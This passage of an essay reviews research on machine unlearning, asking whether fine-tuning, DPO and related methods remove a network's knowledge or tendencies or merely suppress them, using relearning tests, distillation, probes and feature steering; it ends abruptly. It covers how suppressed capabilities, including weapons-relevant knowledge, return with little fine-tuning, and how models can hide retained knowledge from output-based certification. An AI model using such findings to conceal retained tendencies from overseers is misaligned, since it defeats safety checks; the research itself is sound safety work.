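A penalty probably works differently. The deleted rules no longer appeared in the network's training, whereas an agent that learns to avoid red potions still encounters them and has to recognise them. Training therefore tends to maintain the representation, and noise may never destroy it. Nothing similar maintains the pull towards the potions, so it might drift away while recognition survives. However, Luo and colleagues measured nothing that corresponds to a pull, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

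### Relearning French

In a more natural case from the same study, Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before the 100th step, the model had nearly stopped writing French. Its internal handling of French began to deteriorate only after about the 100th step. They could tell because its activity for a proper French sentence became more like its activity for the same words in scrambled order. Until then, a relevant French passage helped the model predict an English sentence as much as an English passage did. By the end of fine-tuning, the French passage hardly helped.

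They then resumed bilingual training from several points in the fine-tuning and compared the results with a control model that had learned only English. After 100 steps of English, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it relearned French nearly as slowly as the English-only model learned it. Judged by relearning speed, the model's French was therefore suppressed at first and close to removed later, although its visible behaviour did not change between the two stages.

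The model lost its French after only 1,000 steps, in which it read about 1% as much text as it had in pretraining. A model pairing English with Turkish, which share less structure, gave similar results. But each of these experiments used a single fine-tuning run. In larger models fine-tuned to change the formatting of computer code, the two stages separated only in some cases.

Relearning in the artificial grammar was less tidy. Between the two stages, the network recovered the deleted rules at the upper three levels much faster than a network starting from random weights learned them. At the bottom level it was always slower than the new network, because those rules are very easy to learn and it first had to undo the suppression. Recovery times also began to rise while the representations were still intact, since further fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. Bouton's warning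 about animals applies here too: slow relearning can reflect strong suppression as well as erasure. (The grammar comparison comes from one network.)

### Wrappers

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning mostly covers up what a model has learned, usually by adding a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, on top of an existing capability.

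In one experiment, a network first learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, with nearly all its practice on the letter a. It was then fine-tuned to count b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a, so it could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the network no longer did the original task. But deleting 5 to 15 well-chosen neurons, which formed the wrapper around the old ability, brought much of that ability back and made the new one worse.

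The training data in that experiment made a wrapper likely, because the old skill was one step away from the new answer. A higher learning rate and strings without that shortcut changed the network more deeply. In a setting closer to an unwanted tendency, Jain and colleagues took small language models that wrote children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then trained them to write twists again. With one of the methods, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never been trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model was at 56% and the control at 31%. After 300 steps they were at 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

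This is good evidence that something survived, though the control's quick progress suggests that twists are easy to learn anyway. Probes could also still detect twists in the fine-tuned models' activity, but a model may need to recognise twists to avoid them. The two-timescale result suggests that the wrapper account describes an early stage. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, and if the 1/η² rule holds for their networks, these lower rates would greatly delay any deeper loss.

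### A few toxic neurons or all of them?

In 2024 Andrew Lee and colleagues proposed a similar explanation of how preference training (DPO) made a language model less toxic. They concluded that it works mainly by reducing the activity of a few neurons that promote toxic words. In their account, the neurons remain, and training only steers the model's activity around them.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, found this explanation incomplete. In four models that had not undergone DPO, the researchers set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to the average level it had after DPO. If those neurons fully explained DPO's effect, this edit should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did. It achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

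The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. A little over half of them moved towards less toxicity and the others towards more, so the net improvement was the difference between two large totals. Neurons that promote toxic language tended to become less active, and those that counter it more active. When Yang, Sondej and colleagues edited all the neurons that had moved in the helpful direction, toxicity fell more than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. But they left out the neurons that had moved towards more toxicity, so matching DPO is less impressive than it sounds.

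The dispute is about how widely the change is spread, and both accounts imply that much of the original mechanism remains. DPO left what each neuron contributes when it fires almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, and shifted only how strongly it fires. Deleting a handful of neurons undid the change in the letter-counting network, but it shouldn't be expected to undo a change of this kind. A developer who checks only the most toxic neurons will miss most of what training did. The behaviour here is a style of output, and neither account addresses whether these models had any motivation to produce toxic text.

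### Less support or more opposition?

An answer can become less likely because the neurons that support it weaken or because others start to oppose it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both effects in models that had supposedly forgotten facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying its activity by the effect that a small change in that activity would have on the probability of the right answer. The neuron supports the answer if the product is positive and opposes it if the product is negative.

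In most of the methods tested, opposition to the answer grew more than support for it fell. One of those methods was gradient ascent, whose push doesn't fade as the answer becomes unlikely. So a fading push can't be the only reason training leaves the original mechanism in place. Adding opposition may be an easier way to lower the output than reducing support.

The measure can grow without any neuron changing its role. With two possible answers, a neuron's effect on a probability contains the same factor p(1 − p) as the fading penalty. That factor is 0.09 when the model is 90% sure and 0.22 when it is 33% sure, so a model that has only become less sure can show more support and more opposition. This could explain some of the growth, and perhaps also the increase in support under one method that surprised Yang, Kim and colleagues. Their other evidence doesn't have this problem. In the later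 layers of a model treated with that method, they could read off which of two answers was right only about 20% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was still using the fact to steer away from the right answer.

They also retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested them on the rest, counting only questions that the model had got wrong before retraining. Accuracy in the Llama model rose from 0% to between 18% and 68%, depending on the method. Each question had three options, so a model that knew nothing could score about 33% by guessing afresh. Only the scores well above that are evidence that the facts survived. Retraining the Llama model on unrelated instructions raised its accuracy to at most 33%, which guessing alone could explain.

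The proposed remedy adds a term to the loss that stops opposition from growing, so that training has to weaken the support instead. After retraining on a tenth of the questions, the Llama model treated this way scored 15%, compared with 48% for the same method without the term. A Qwen model scored 5%, compared with 28%. A low score could mean either that the facts were gone or that the model still held them but kept giving wrong answers. But in the later layers, right answers could now be distinguished from wrong ones no better than by chance, which favours removal. If the remedy works as intended, suppression results from the training objective and is not unavoidable in networks.

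### Changes near the output

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) looked at which layers change. They taught two models, with seven and nine billion weights, facts about 200 invented authors. They then used DPO to train the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of those authors, and compared the models' activity in five languages before and after this training.

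In the early and middle layers, the patterns of activity for a question and its translation were about as similar after the treatment as before. The main differences appeared in the later layers, where the model turns what it has worked out into words. This suggests the model still looks up the fact but then fails to state it. Xiang and colleagues caution that such similarities are high even between unrelated questions and don't prove the model is retrieving anything. A second analysis found treated and untreated models clearly separated by the tenth layer on Chinese questions, so the change isn't confined to the end of the network.

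Their best evidence comes from reversing the change. They made a copy of the original model forget a different set of authors and recorded how this changed its activity in each layer. They then subtracted that difference from the treated model's activity while it answered questions about the two authors it was supposed to have forgotten. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in the Qwen model and about 90% in the Gemma model. Random changes of the same size recovered much less.

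Relearning tests always leave some doubt about whether the retraining taught the model something new. This test used no retraining, and the correction came entirely from questions about other authors, so the recovered facts must still have been in the treated model. The treatment had apparently produced a fairly general tendency not to answer, which worked in much the same way across authors and languages. Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the correction on the forgotten questions, so the recovery rates are best cases. The half of the facts that the Qwen model didn't recover may have been erased, or a single correction for all facts may have been too crude to recover them.

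## If two models behave identically, can one still carry the old tendency?

Most of the treated models discussed so far still behaved differently from a model that had never learned the material. Some chose wrong answers more often than chance, and others answered "I don't know" about particular authors. Such differences hint that training has covered something up. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed them by training a model to copy, as closely as possible, a control that had never been trained on the material. Their results concern knowledge and skill.

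### Copying a model that never saw Korean

They began with two language models of 100 million weights each. The bilingual model had read a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while the never-trained control had read only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the control's outputs on both English and Korean text. The loss was the gap between the control's next-token probabilities and the copy's, measured by the KL divergence:

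$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here p stands for the control's probabilities and q for the copy's. If the control gives two tokens 0.5 each and the copy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. It is 0 only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and in the experiment it fell close to 0. The bilingual model now predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never been trained on it.

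Lee and colleagues also trained a second copy of the control, this time starting from random weights. They fine-tuned the control and both copies on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, judging each model by the rate that gave its best Korean performance. The formerly bilingual copy learned Korean much faster than the other two. The copy that started from random weights learned it at nearly the same speed as the control, so the copying itself can't explain the difference. The two copies had the same training target and nearly the same outputs, but started from different weights.

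The arithmetic version gave the same result. The original model trained on all four operations and ordinary English text, while the control trained on extra English in place of multiplication and division. After copying the control's behaviour, the original model still relearned multiplication and division faster than the control or a fresh copy learned them.

The outputs were only nearly identical, and only on the kinds of text the researchers used, so the small remaining differences may have revealed the Korean. But a network with two weights shows that even perfect agreement wouldn't settle whether one model still carries the old tendency.

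Suppose a network detects cheese with strength v and turns the detection into a pull with strength u, so that the logit for stepping towards the cheese is u × v. In one network, v is 1 and u is 0, because training has cut the link between them. In another, which has barely learned to detect cheese, v is 0.1 and u is 0. Both logits are 0 in every maze, so no test of behaviour can tell the networks apart. Now train both towards a logit of 1, using gradient descent on half the squared error with a step size of 0.1:

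$$u \leftarrow u + 0.1\,(1 - uv)\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + 0.1\,(1 - uv)\,u$$

The first training step raises u to 0.1 in the network that detects cheese well, but only to 0.01 in the other. The logit reaches 0.5 after 6 steps in the good detector and after 31 in the poor one. Networks with different weights can produce the same outputs but respond differently to further training.

### Damage, then repair

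Copying a model into random weights did not transfer the Korean, so Lee and colleagues used copying as a removal method. A developer wouldn't normally have a control model that was never trained on the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the skill with an existing method and trained a fresh network to copy the suppressed model. With each of the three suppression methods they tried, the copy was harder to retrain on the skill than the model it had copied. In some cases it relearned the skill almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

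The copy improved less when the suppressed model was a poor teacher. One method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the operations it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a better method.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly before repairing it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

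θ is the list of weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 that draws a noise value of 0.3 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3, or about 0.22. So at these settings the damage consists mostly of shrinking every weight. The damaged network then learns to copy the suppressed model until it has regained 95% of that model's performance on the wanted material, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

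More damage made the old skill harder to bring back but lengthened the repair. For Korean, this trade-off was roughly linear, and even a damage level (α) of 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before the benefit was worthwhile. At the strongest setting, a model treated with this method, called UNDO, resisted relearning as strongly as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60% to 80% as much computation as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

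Lee and colleagues also used the method on a two-billion-weight model, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. It again slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a broad test of general knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

### Is cheap removal an incoherent goal?

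The study's first author has since argued, speaking only for himself, that suppression and removal are fundamentally different and that no method using little compute may ever achieve removal. On his view, training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and those weights support many behaviours at once. A network therefore isn't organised by capability, and what people call a single capability is a consequence of the whole structure. An unlearning method that barely changes the weights can only disconnect the structure from the output, and a little fine-tuning reconnects it. Real removal means rebuilding the structure, which takes more compute the more of it has to change. He concludes that the goal of finding a robust method that uses little compute may be incoherent.

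The experiments support part of this. The weights were still wrong after the outputs had been corrected, and in the Korean and arithmetic tests the methods that used less compute soon lost their effect under retraining. But the failure of the known methods doesn't prove that no low-compute method exists, and a goal can take a lot of compute to achieve and still be coherent. In Samanta and colleagues' network, training on the other outputs almost erased feature B without anyone rebuilding the network, though the network was tiny and B was independent of everything else.

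The size of what is being removed probably matters too. Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data. If removal gets harder as more structure has to change, a tendency that a model learned late from a few thousand examples might be much easier to remove. Nobody has shown this, but it follows more naturally from his account than general pessimism about removal does.

The claim of a difference in kind also fits poorly with the results for partial damage. Resistance to relearning increased gradually with α, and no threshold separated suppressed models from models that had lost the skill. Models at the two ends of the scale clearly differ, but for a model in the middle, measuring its resistance to relearning is more useful than assigning it to one category or the other.

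### Savings

Psychology has had such a measurement since the nineteenth century. Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed how long he needed to learn them again. His measure, called savings, is the share of the original effort that the relearner is spared:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_{\text{first}} - T_{\text{again}}}{T_{\text{first}}}$$

If a list took 1,000 seconds to learn and 600 to relearn, the savings are 40%, even if the learner could not recall any of its syllables before relearning it. For a network, the natural comparison is the time a never-trained control needs. With the poor cheese detector as the control, the good detector's savings are (31 − 6)/31, or 81%.

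Researchers noticed early that networks could recover what they seemed to have lost. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave each connection two weights instead of the usual one. According to *Fast weights with rehearsal*, a later write-up of the experiment, one weight changes slowly and lasts, while the other changes fast and decays. The network learned one set of associations and then a second, which appeared to overwrite the first. Brief practice on a small part of the first set then restored all of it.

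Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, showed that when a network recalls a set of associations imperfectly, training it on an unrelated set usually improves its recall of the first. They attribute this to the very large number of weights, so the effect shouldn't be limited to one type of network. If a suppressed behaviour returns after harmless fine-tuning, that doesn't mean the model learned it from the new data.

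### Fast relearning without the old tendency

A Spanish speaker will pick up Italian quickly without ever having known it. A network can likewise learn a behaviour quickly because it has related knowledge. Measuring how much of the speed comes from that knowledge requires a control that has the same knowledge but was never trained on the behaviour. The control also needs comparable general ability, since a damaged model may learn everything slowly.

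Even with a control, retraining a model on the forgotten material teaches it that material again. A better design is to retrain on some of the forgotten items and test on the others, as Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did with facts in 2024, and Yang, Kim and colleagues did with facts about celebrities. *Free-Lunch Learning* explains why this should work. It proves that when a neural network model stores associations in shared weights, relearning some partly forgotten ones helps bring back the rest, and that this effect becomes more likely as the number of weights grows.

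A calculation for a one-layer linear network shows why the effect is a sign of earlier learning. Take two unrelated facts whose input patterns have a cosine of ρ, and correct the network's answer on one of them with the smallest possible change to the weights. The average squared error on the other fact is then multiplied by

$$1-\rho^2 \ \text{ if the network once knew both}, \qquad 1+\rho^2 \ \text{ if it never knew either}$$

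With a cosine of 0.5, the error on the untouched fact falls by a quarter in the network that once knew both and rises by a quarter in the one that knew neither. In the once-trained network, a single displacement of the weights caused both errors, so undoing part of it tends to help with both. In the untrained network, the answers have nothing to do with each other, and learning one merely interferes. (The calculation assumes that forgetting moved the weights in random directions. A penalty moves them in a particular direction, so its effects could be larger, smaller or even reversed.)

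This design works less well for motivations, because they aren't a list of separate items. A developer could retrain a model to flatter users about their poems, then test whether it also flatters them about their business plans. But a model with no history of flattery might generalise in the same way, so the test still needs such a model as a control.

Choosing a control is also harder for a motivation. In the network with the good cheese detector, u is 0, so the network has no pull towards cheese and its motivation is gone in the sense used here. Its savings are still 81%, because it recognises cheese. A model that selectively avoids something must also recognise it, so it will relearn an attraction to it faster than a model that has never encountered it. The control should therefore be a model that recognises the thing equally well but was never drawn to it. This problem doesn't arise in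 the same form with Korean, because there the test is meant to detect surviving knowledge.

### Slow relearning without removal

Some of Bouton's animals relearned more slowly than they had first learned, and networks can do something similar on a larger scale.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models of up to about a billion weights from scratch, with medical knowledge as the unwanted material. They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. They then trained the models on the rest, taking one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents every 50 steps. Afterwards they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many millions of tokens of fine-tuning this took. RMU is a method that scrambles a finished model's internal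 response to the unwanted material.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The filtered model is a reasonable stand-in for a never-trained control, though some medical text must have slipped through the filter. At the largest size, the suppressed model needed 20.36 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model, so its savings are 1 − 20.36, or about −19. A model can't lose more than all of its medical knowledge, so something must be making medicine harder to learn. The amount of fine-tuning needed to relearn therefore depends on both what remains of the old learning and whatever now obstructs new learning.

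It isn't clear why the suppressed models need more fine-tuning to relearn medicine. A worse starting point is not enough to explain it, because at the largest size the RMU model did worse on medical questions before fine-tuning and still needed only 0.15 million tokens. Damage to neighbouring subjects doesn't seem to explain it either, since the suppressed model had lost less biology knowledge than the RMU model. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the suppressed models contain less leftover medical knowledge or organise what they know differently.

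One of their side experiments shows that a model's performance reveals little about how much fine-tuning it needs to relearn suppressed knowledge. Training algorithms keep running averages of past updates. When pretraining and suppression shared these averages, the smallest model's loss on medical papers was 10.99 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 higher when the averages were separate. But most of the extra loss from sharing the averages disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the two models needed about the same amount of fine-tuning in total.

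The twentyfold figure also depends on the test. With longer fine-tuning, the two largest suppressed models did about as well on medical questions as models trained with token-level filtering, even though the filtered models had needed much less text to reach the original threshold. The 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, so anyone with the weights could undo the suppression with little training. The result comes from one pretraining run per setting and concerns knowledge rather than motivation.

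### Forgetting that reverses and forgetting that doesn't

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) use relearning to classify the outcomes of unlearning. They call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning nearly restores performance on the forgotten material, and catastrophic if the model also loses material it was supposed to keep. These two distinctions give four regimes, and developers want the one in which forgetting is irreversible but not catastrophic.

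Researchers made a six-billion-weight model forget 100 batches of scientific abstracts and computer code, one after another, by training it on random tokens in place of the correct ones. They did this once at a low learning rate and once at a rate six times higher. Accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 78.9% to 0.1% in one model and 0.0% in the other, and accuracy on other texts also collapsed. The two models behaved almost identically on these tests. After fine-tuning on the forgotten texts, the low-rate model recovered to 80.8%, while the high-rate model reached only 4.3%.

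Most attempts at recovery would not have revealed the difference. In a similar model whose accuracy had fallen to 0%, Xu and colleagues tried rewording the inputs, adding a jailbreak, supplying five examples from the forgotten texts, and storing the weights at lower precision. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, but fine-tuning brought it back to 78.2%. They then varied the data used for fine-tuning (amounts are given as a share of the forgotten set's size).

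| Amount of fine-tuning text | Forgotten texts | Retained texts | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The recovery from unrelated text resembles Harvey and Stone's result, but it is weaker evidence of surviving memory than it seems. The model had lost its ability to handle any kind of text, and a model with that ability restored would presumably do fairly well on scientific abstracts it had never seen. Only a control model never trained on the forgotten texts could show how much of the 65.7% came from surviving memory of them, and these comparisons didn't include one. In some runs, fine-tuning on the forgotten texts raised accuracy above its original level, to as much as 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have sharpened the model's representations,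 but a simpler possibility is that the fine-tuning taught the model something new.

They found the ideal regime only under restricted conditions. Updating just the most influential weights lowered accuracy on the forgotten texts from 78.9% to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on retained texts raised it only to 46.9%. But accuracy on retained texts had also dropped by almost ten points, and this fine-tuning didn't use the forgotten texts. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forgotten texts was enough to restore performance. They therefore call the result "seemingly irreversible".

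### Certifying removal without the control

These comparisons would all be easier to interpret with a control model that was never trained on the target material, but training one is too expensive outside small experiments. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tested how much can be learned without such a control. They taught small language models a few invented facts, then produced 820 models using treatments meant to make them forget four of those facts. For each of the 45 combinations of model and random seed, they also trained a control on the same material without the four facts.

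The usual standard compares a treated model with the control on the phrasings used in training. On reworded versions of the forgotten facts, treated models that met this standard still had a loss 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them, a factor of about 17 in probability. A treated model can therefore match a control on one set of questions and still differ greatly on another. Lee and colleagues' finding applies even when the match is much closer.

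The control's loss on individual facts also changed when Yang and Yeung retrained it with new random draws. In a typical model family, one comparison in ten differed by more than 0.93 nats. In the noisiest family, one in ten differed by more than 2.92. So "indistinguishable from a model that never learned it" can only mean that the treated model falls within this spread.

Their best test without a control compares the forgotten facts with other invented facts that no model ever saw. If the forgotten facts are easier for a treated model than the unseen ones, by more than they were before the model learned anything, it has kept something. The test needs enough unseen facts. With four forgotten and four unseen facts, there are only 70 ways to divide the eight ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. A developer who screens 20 treated models and allows a 5% chance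 of a false alarm overall needs a p-value of 1/400 or less for each model, so a test with four unseen facts can't flag any model, however much it has kept. With 16 unseen facts and the same four forgotten ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845.

With that number, the test rejected the model that still retained the facts 45 times out of 45 and accepted the control 44 times. The test can show that a model has kept something, but passing it is weak evidence of removal. Of the 322 treated models that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

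Yang and Yeung also tried stricter certificates. They first required low loss on the facts to be kept and little lasting change after the model relearned the forgotten ones. The never-trained control met all the requirements in only 1 of the 45 cases, because even the untreated model usually couldn't meet the thresholds. When they instead based the thresholds on the control's performance, 38 of the 820 treated models qualified, in 15 of the 45 cases. But this certificate requires the never-trained control, which a developer doesn't have. Also, 29 of the 38 came from the model family whose controls varied most, so its tolerance was widest.

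Yang and Yeung also built fakes that kept the knowledge but hid it. One subtracted 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers, which is suppression by construction. In 12 of the 45 cases, it passed every test of the model's outputs, including the comparison with the control. Yang and Yeung point out that detecting it would require either looking inside the model or running a relearning test, since the model would relearn the facts instantly. Another fake sent questions about the forgotten facts to the original, untaught model and everything else to the model that knew them. It passed the test based on unseen facts in 10 cases.

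The test is also limited when the forgotten material can be worked out from what remains. On a standard benchmark of facts about invented authors, the control's loss on the forgotten facts was only about 0.5 to 2, although it had never been trained on them. Its loss on entirely new questions was about 8. The unseen facts were therefore the wrong standard for comparison, and the test rejected every treated model. Yang and Yeung prove that, under their assumptions, no method of this kind can choose correctly unless it can infer from the available measurements how well the control would perform.

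Motivations may often develop without being directly rewarded. For example, a model that learns to please its users might come to flatter them even if nobody had ever rewarded flattery. If a developer penalized flattery in such a model and some remained, they would need a control to tell whether it had survived the penalty or would have developed anyway.

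## Can looking inside the network settle the matter?

Relearning tests work best with a never-trained control, which developers rarely have. An alternative is to look for the old tendency inside the treated network, usually with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from the network's internal activations. A successful probe doesn't establish whether the network uses the information to recognise a behaviour, to produce it or to be drawn to it. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang assigned arbitrary labels to words and found that probes often learned to predict these too, although the network was unlikely to have any use for them.

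A failed probe shows even less, because another kind of predictor might have succeeded, or the probe may have had too few examples to learn from. In Samanta and colleagues' network, for example, decision trees succeeded where linear probes barely beat guessing.

### Information for a particular reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to whoever is reading it. One of their examples is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard definition, which the corridor example used, the messages carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. By the paper's definition, they carry almost none for any reader with realistic computing power.

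Let V be the class of predictors that a reader can use. The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor f in V can achieve. The V-information is the amount by which seeing X lowers it:

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right], \qquad I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

If V, the class of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. With a narrower class it can be much smaller. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and there is cheese ahead exactly when they have the same sign. A linear probe gets 0 bits about the cheese from them, because no weighted sum beats a constant guess on log-loss. A probe that can multiply the two activations gets the full bit.

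If the network's next layer does the multiplying, a linear probe on that layer also recovers the full bit. V-information can therefore grow from one layer to the next, unlike ordinary mutual information about the input. So when a linear probe fails at one layer, later layers may still be able to use the information.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasing method that Samanta and colleagues used, proves that linear probes must fail to detect a concept exactly when the average activations are the same with and without it. The method makes these averages equal. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. In a test on short biographies, LEACE reduced linear prediction of the person's gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

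The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear readers. In the cheese example, both averages are already 0, so LEACE would leave the activations unchanged, even though together they determine whether there is cheese ahead.

The theorem doesn't cover every use of a linear score either. It applies to convex losses such as log-loss, and the share of right answers isn't a convex loss. Someone who adds the two activations and answers "cheese" only when the sum is 2 will be right 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, the ranking measure that Samanta and colleagues used.

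*LEACE* conjectures that nobody can feasibly prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without damaging the other information in the activations, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

The claim that information is gone from a layer is incomplete unless it specifies which kinds of decoder can't recover it. The claim can be exactly true for linear probes trained on log-loss, but it is almost never true if any decoder is allowed. This is because a layer that gives every input a different pattern of activity contains everything about the input, even in a network that never had the tendency.

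### Information that the network doesn't use

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe reads by deleting that information and seeing what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another, and continued until no probe did much better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

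In the first version of the experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

| Property deleted | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
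| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information did no harm, so the last stage of the network apparently doesn't use it. Part of speech was about as easy to read, and deleting it did a lot of damage. The random control matters most in the last row, because deleting 738 directions leaves almost nothing of BERT's activity, and most of the damage in that row would have occurred whatever the directions represented.

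Such a result holds only for one place in the network and one task. When the word was hidden from BERT, deleting information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. Later layers can also recover deleted information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probes of later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

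The size of the effect also depends on the eraser. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment, deleting 17 dimensions instead of the 360 deleted by the older method. The most damaging deletions were now at layer 11 rather than layer 6. In a second experiment, on a language model with seven billion weights, LEACE erased part of speech from every layer, which raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, and deleting random directions made no difference. Using only the cruder eraser would have led researchers to overestimate how much the model relies on part of speech.

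Deletion has a more basic limitation as a test of suppression. It detects only what the network is currently using, and a suppressed motivation may contribute nothing to the output. If a later layer blocks the pull towards cheese, deleting the pull leaves the output unchanged, and the result is the same as if there were no pull. To detect an idle mechanism, an experimenter has to activate it artificially.

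### Putting the features back

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this with image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion*. They took a network that others had pretrained on a very large set of images and fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes. They then applied 12 methods meant to make it forget one class (birds in one dataset, petrol pumps in another), so their results are about knowledge rather than motivation.

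A sparse autoencoder, applied here to activations, supplied 20 features for birds and 40 for petrol pumps. Deleting them from the original network lowered its accuracy on the class by at least 82.8 points and hardly affected the other classes. Jang and colleagues then showed each treated network pictures of the forgotten class and changed the value of each of these features to

$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{treated}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{treated}})$$

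where the original value comes from the untreated network looking at the same picture, and α was 10. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class. For petrol pumps, it was below 1% before steering with every method.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, layer 8 | Birds, layer 10 | Pumps, layer 8 | Pumps, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0.0% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 43.4% | 99.0% |
| Finetune | 46.9% | 45.9% | 94.0% | 0.7% | 84.7% |
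| AdvNegGrad | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 82.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.3% | 99.8% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 63.3% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 100.0% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 0.1% | 27.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| EU-K | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L1-Sparse | 0.0% | 97.6% | 99.4% | 84.7% | 96.9% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 2.2% | 48.3% | 13.6% | 38.6% |
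| UNSIR | 0.0% | 38.5% | 86.7% | 20.8% | 82.3% |

Steering at layer 10 raised accuracy above 80% on both datasets for eight of the 12 methods. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the forgotten class, and that EU-K, which resets layers, deletes it.

I doubt that the numbers support either conclusion so directly.

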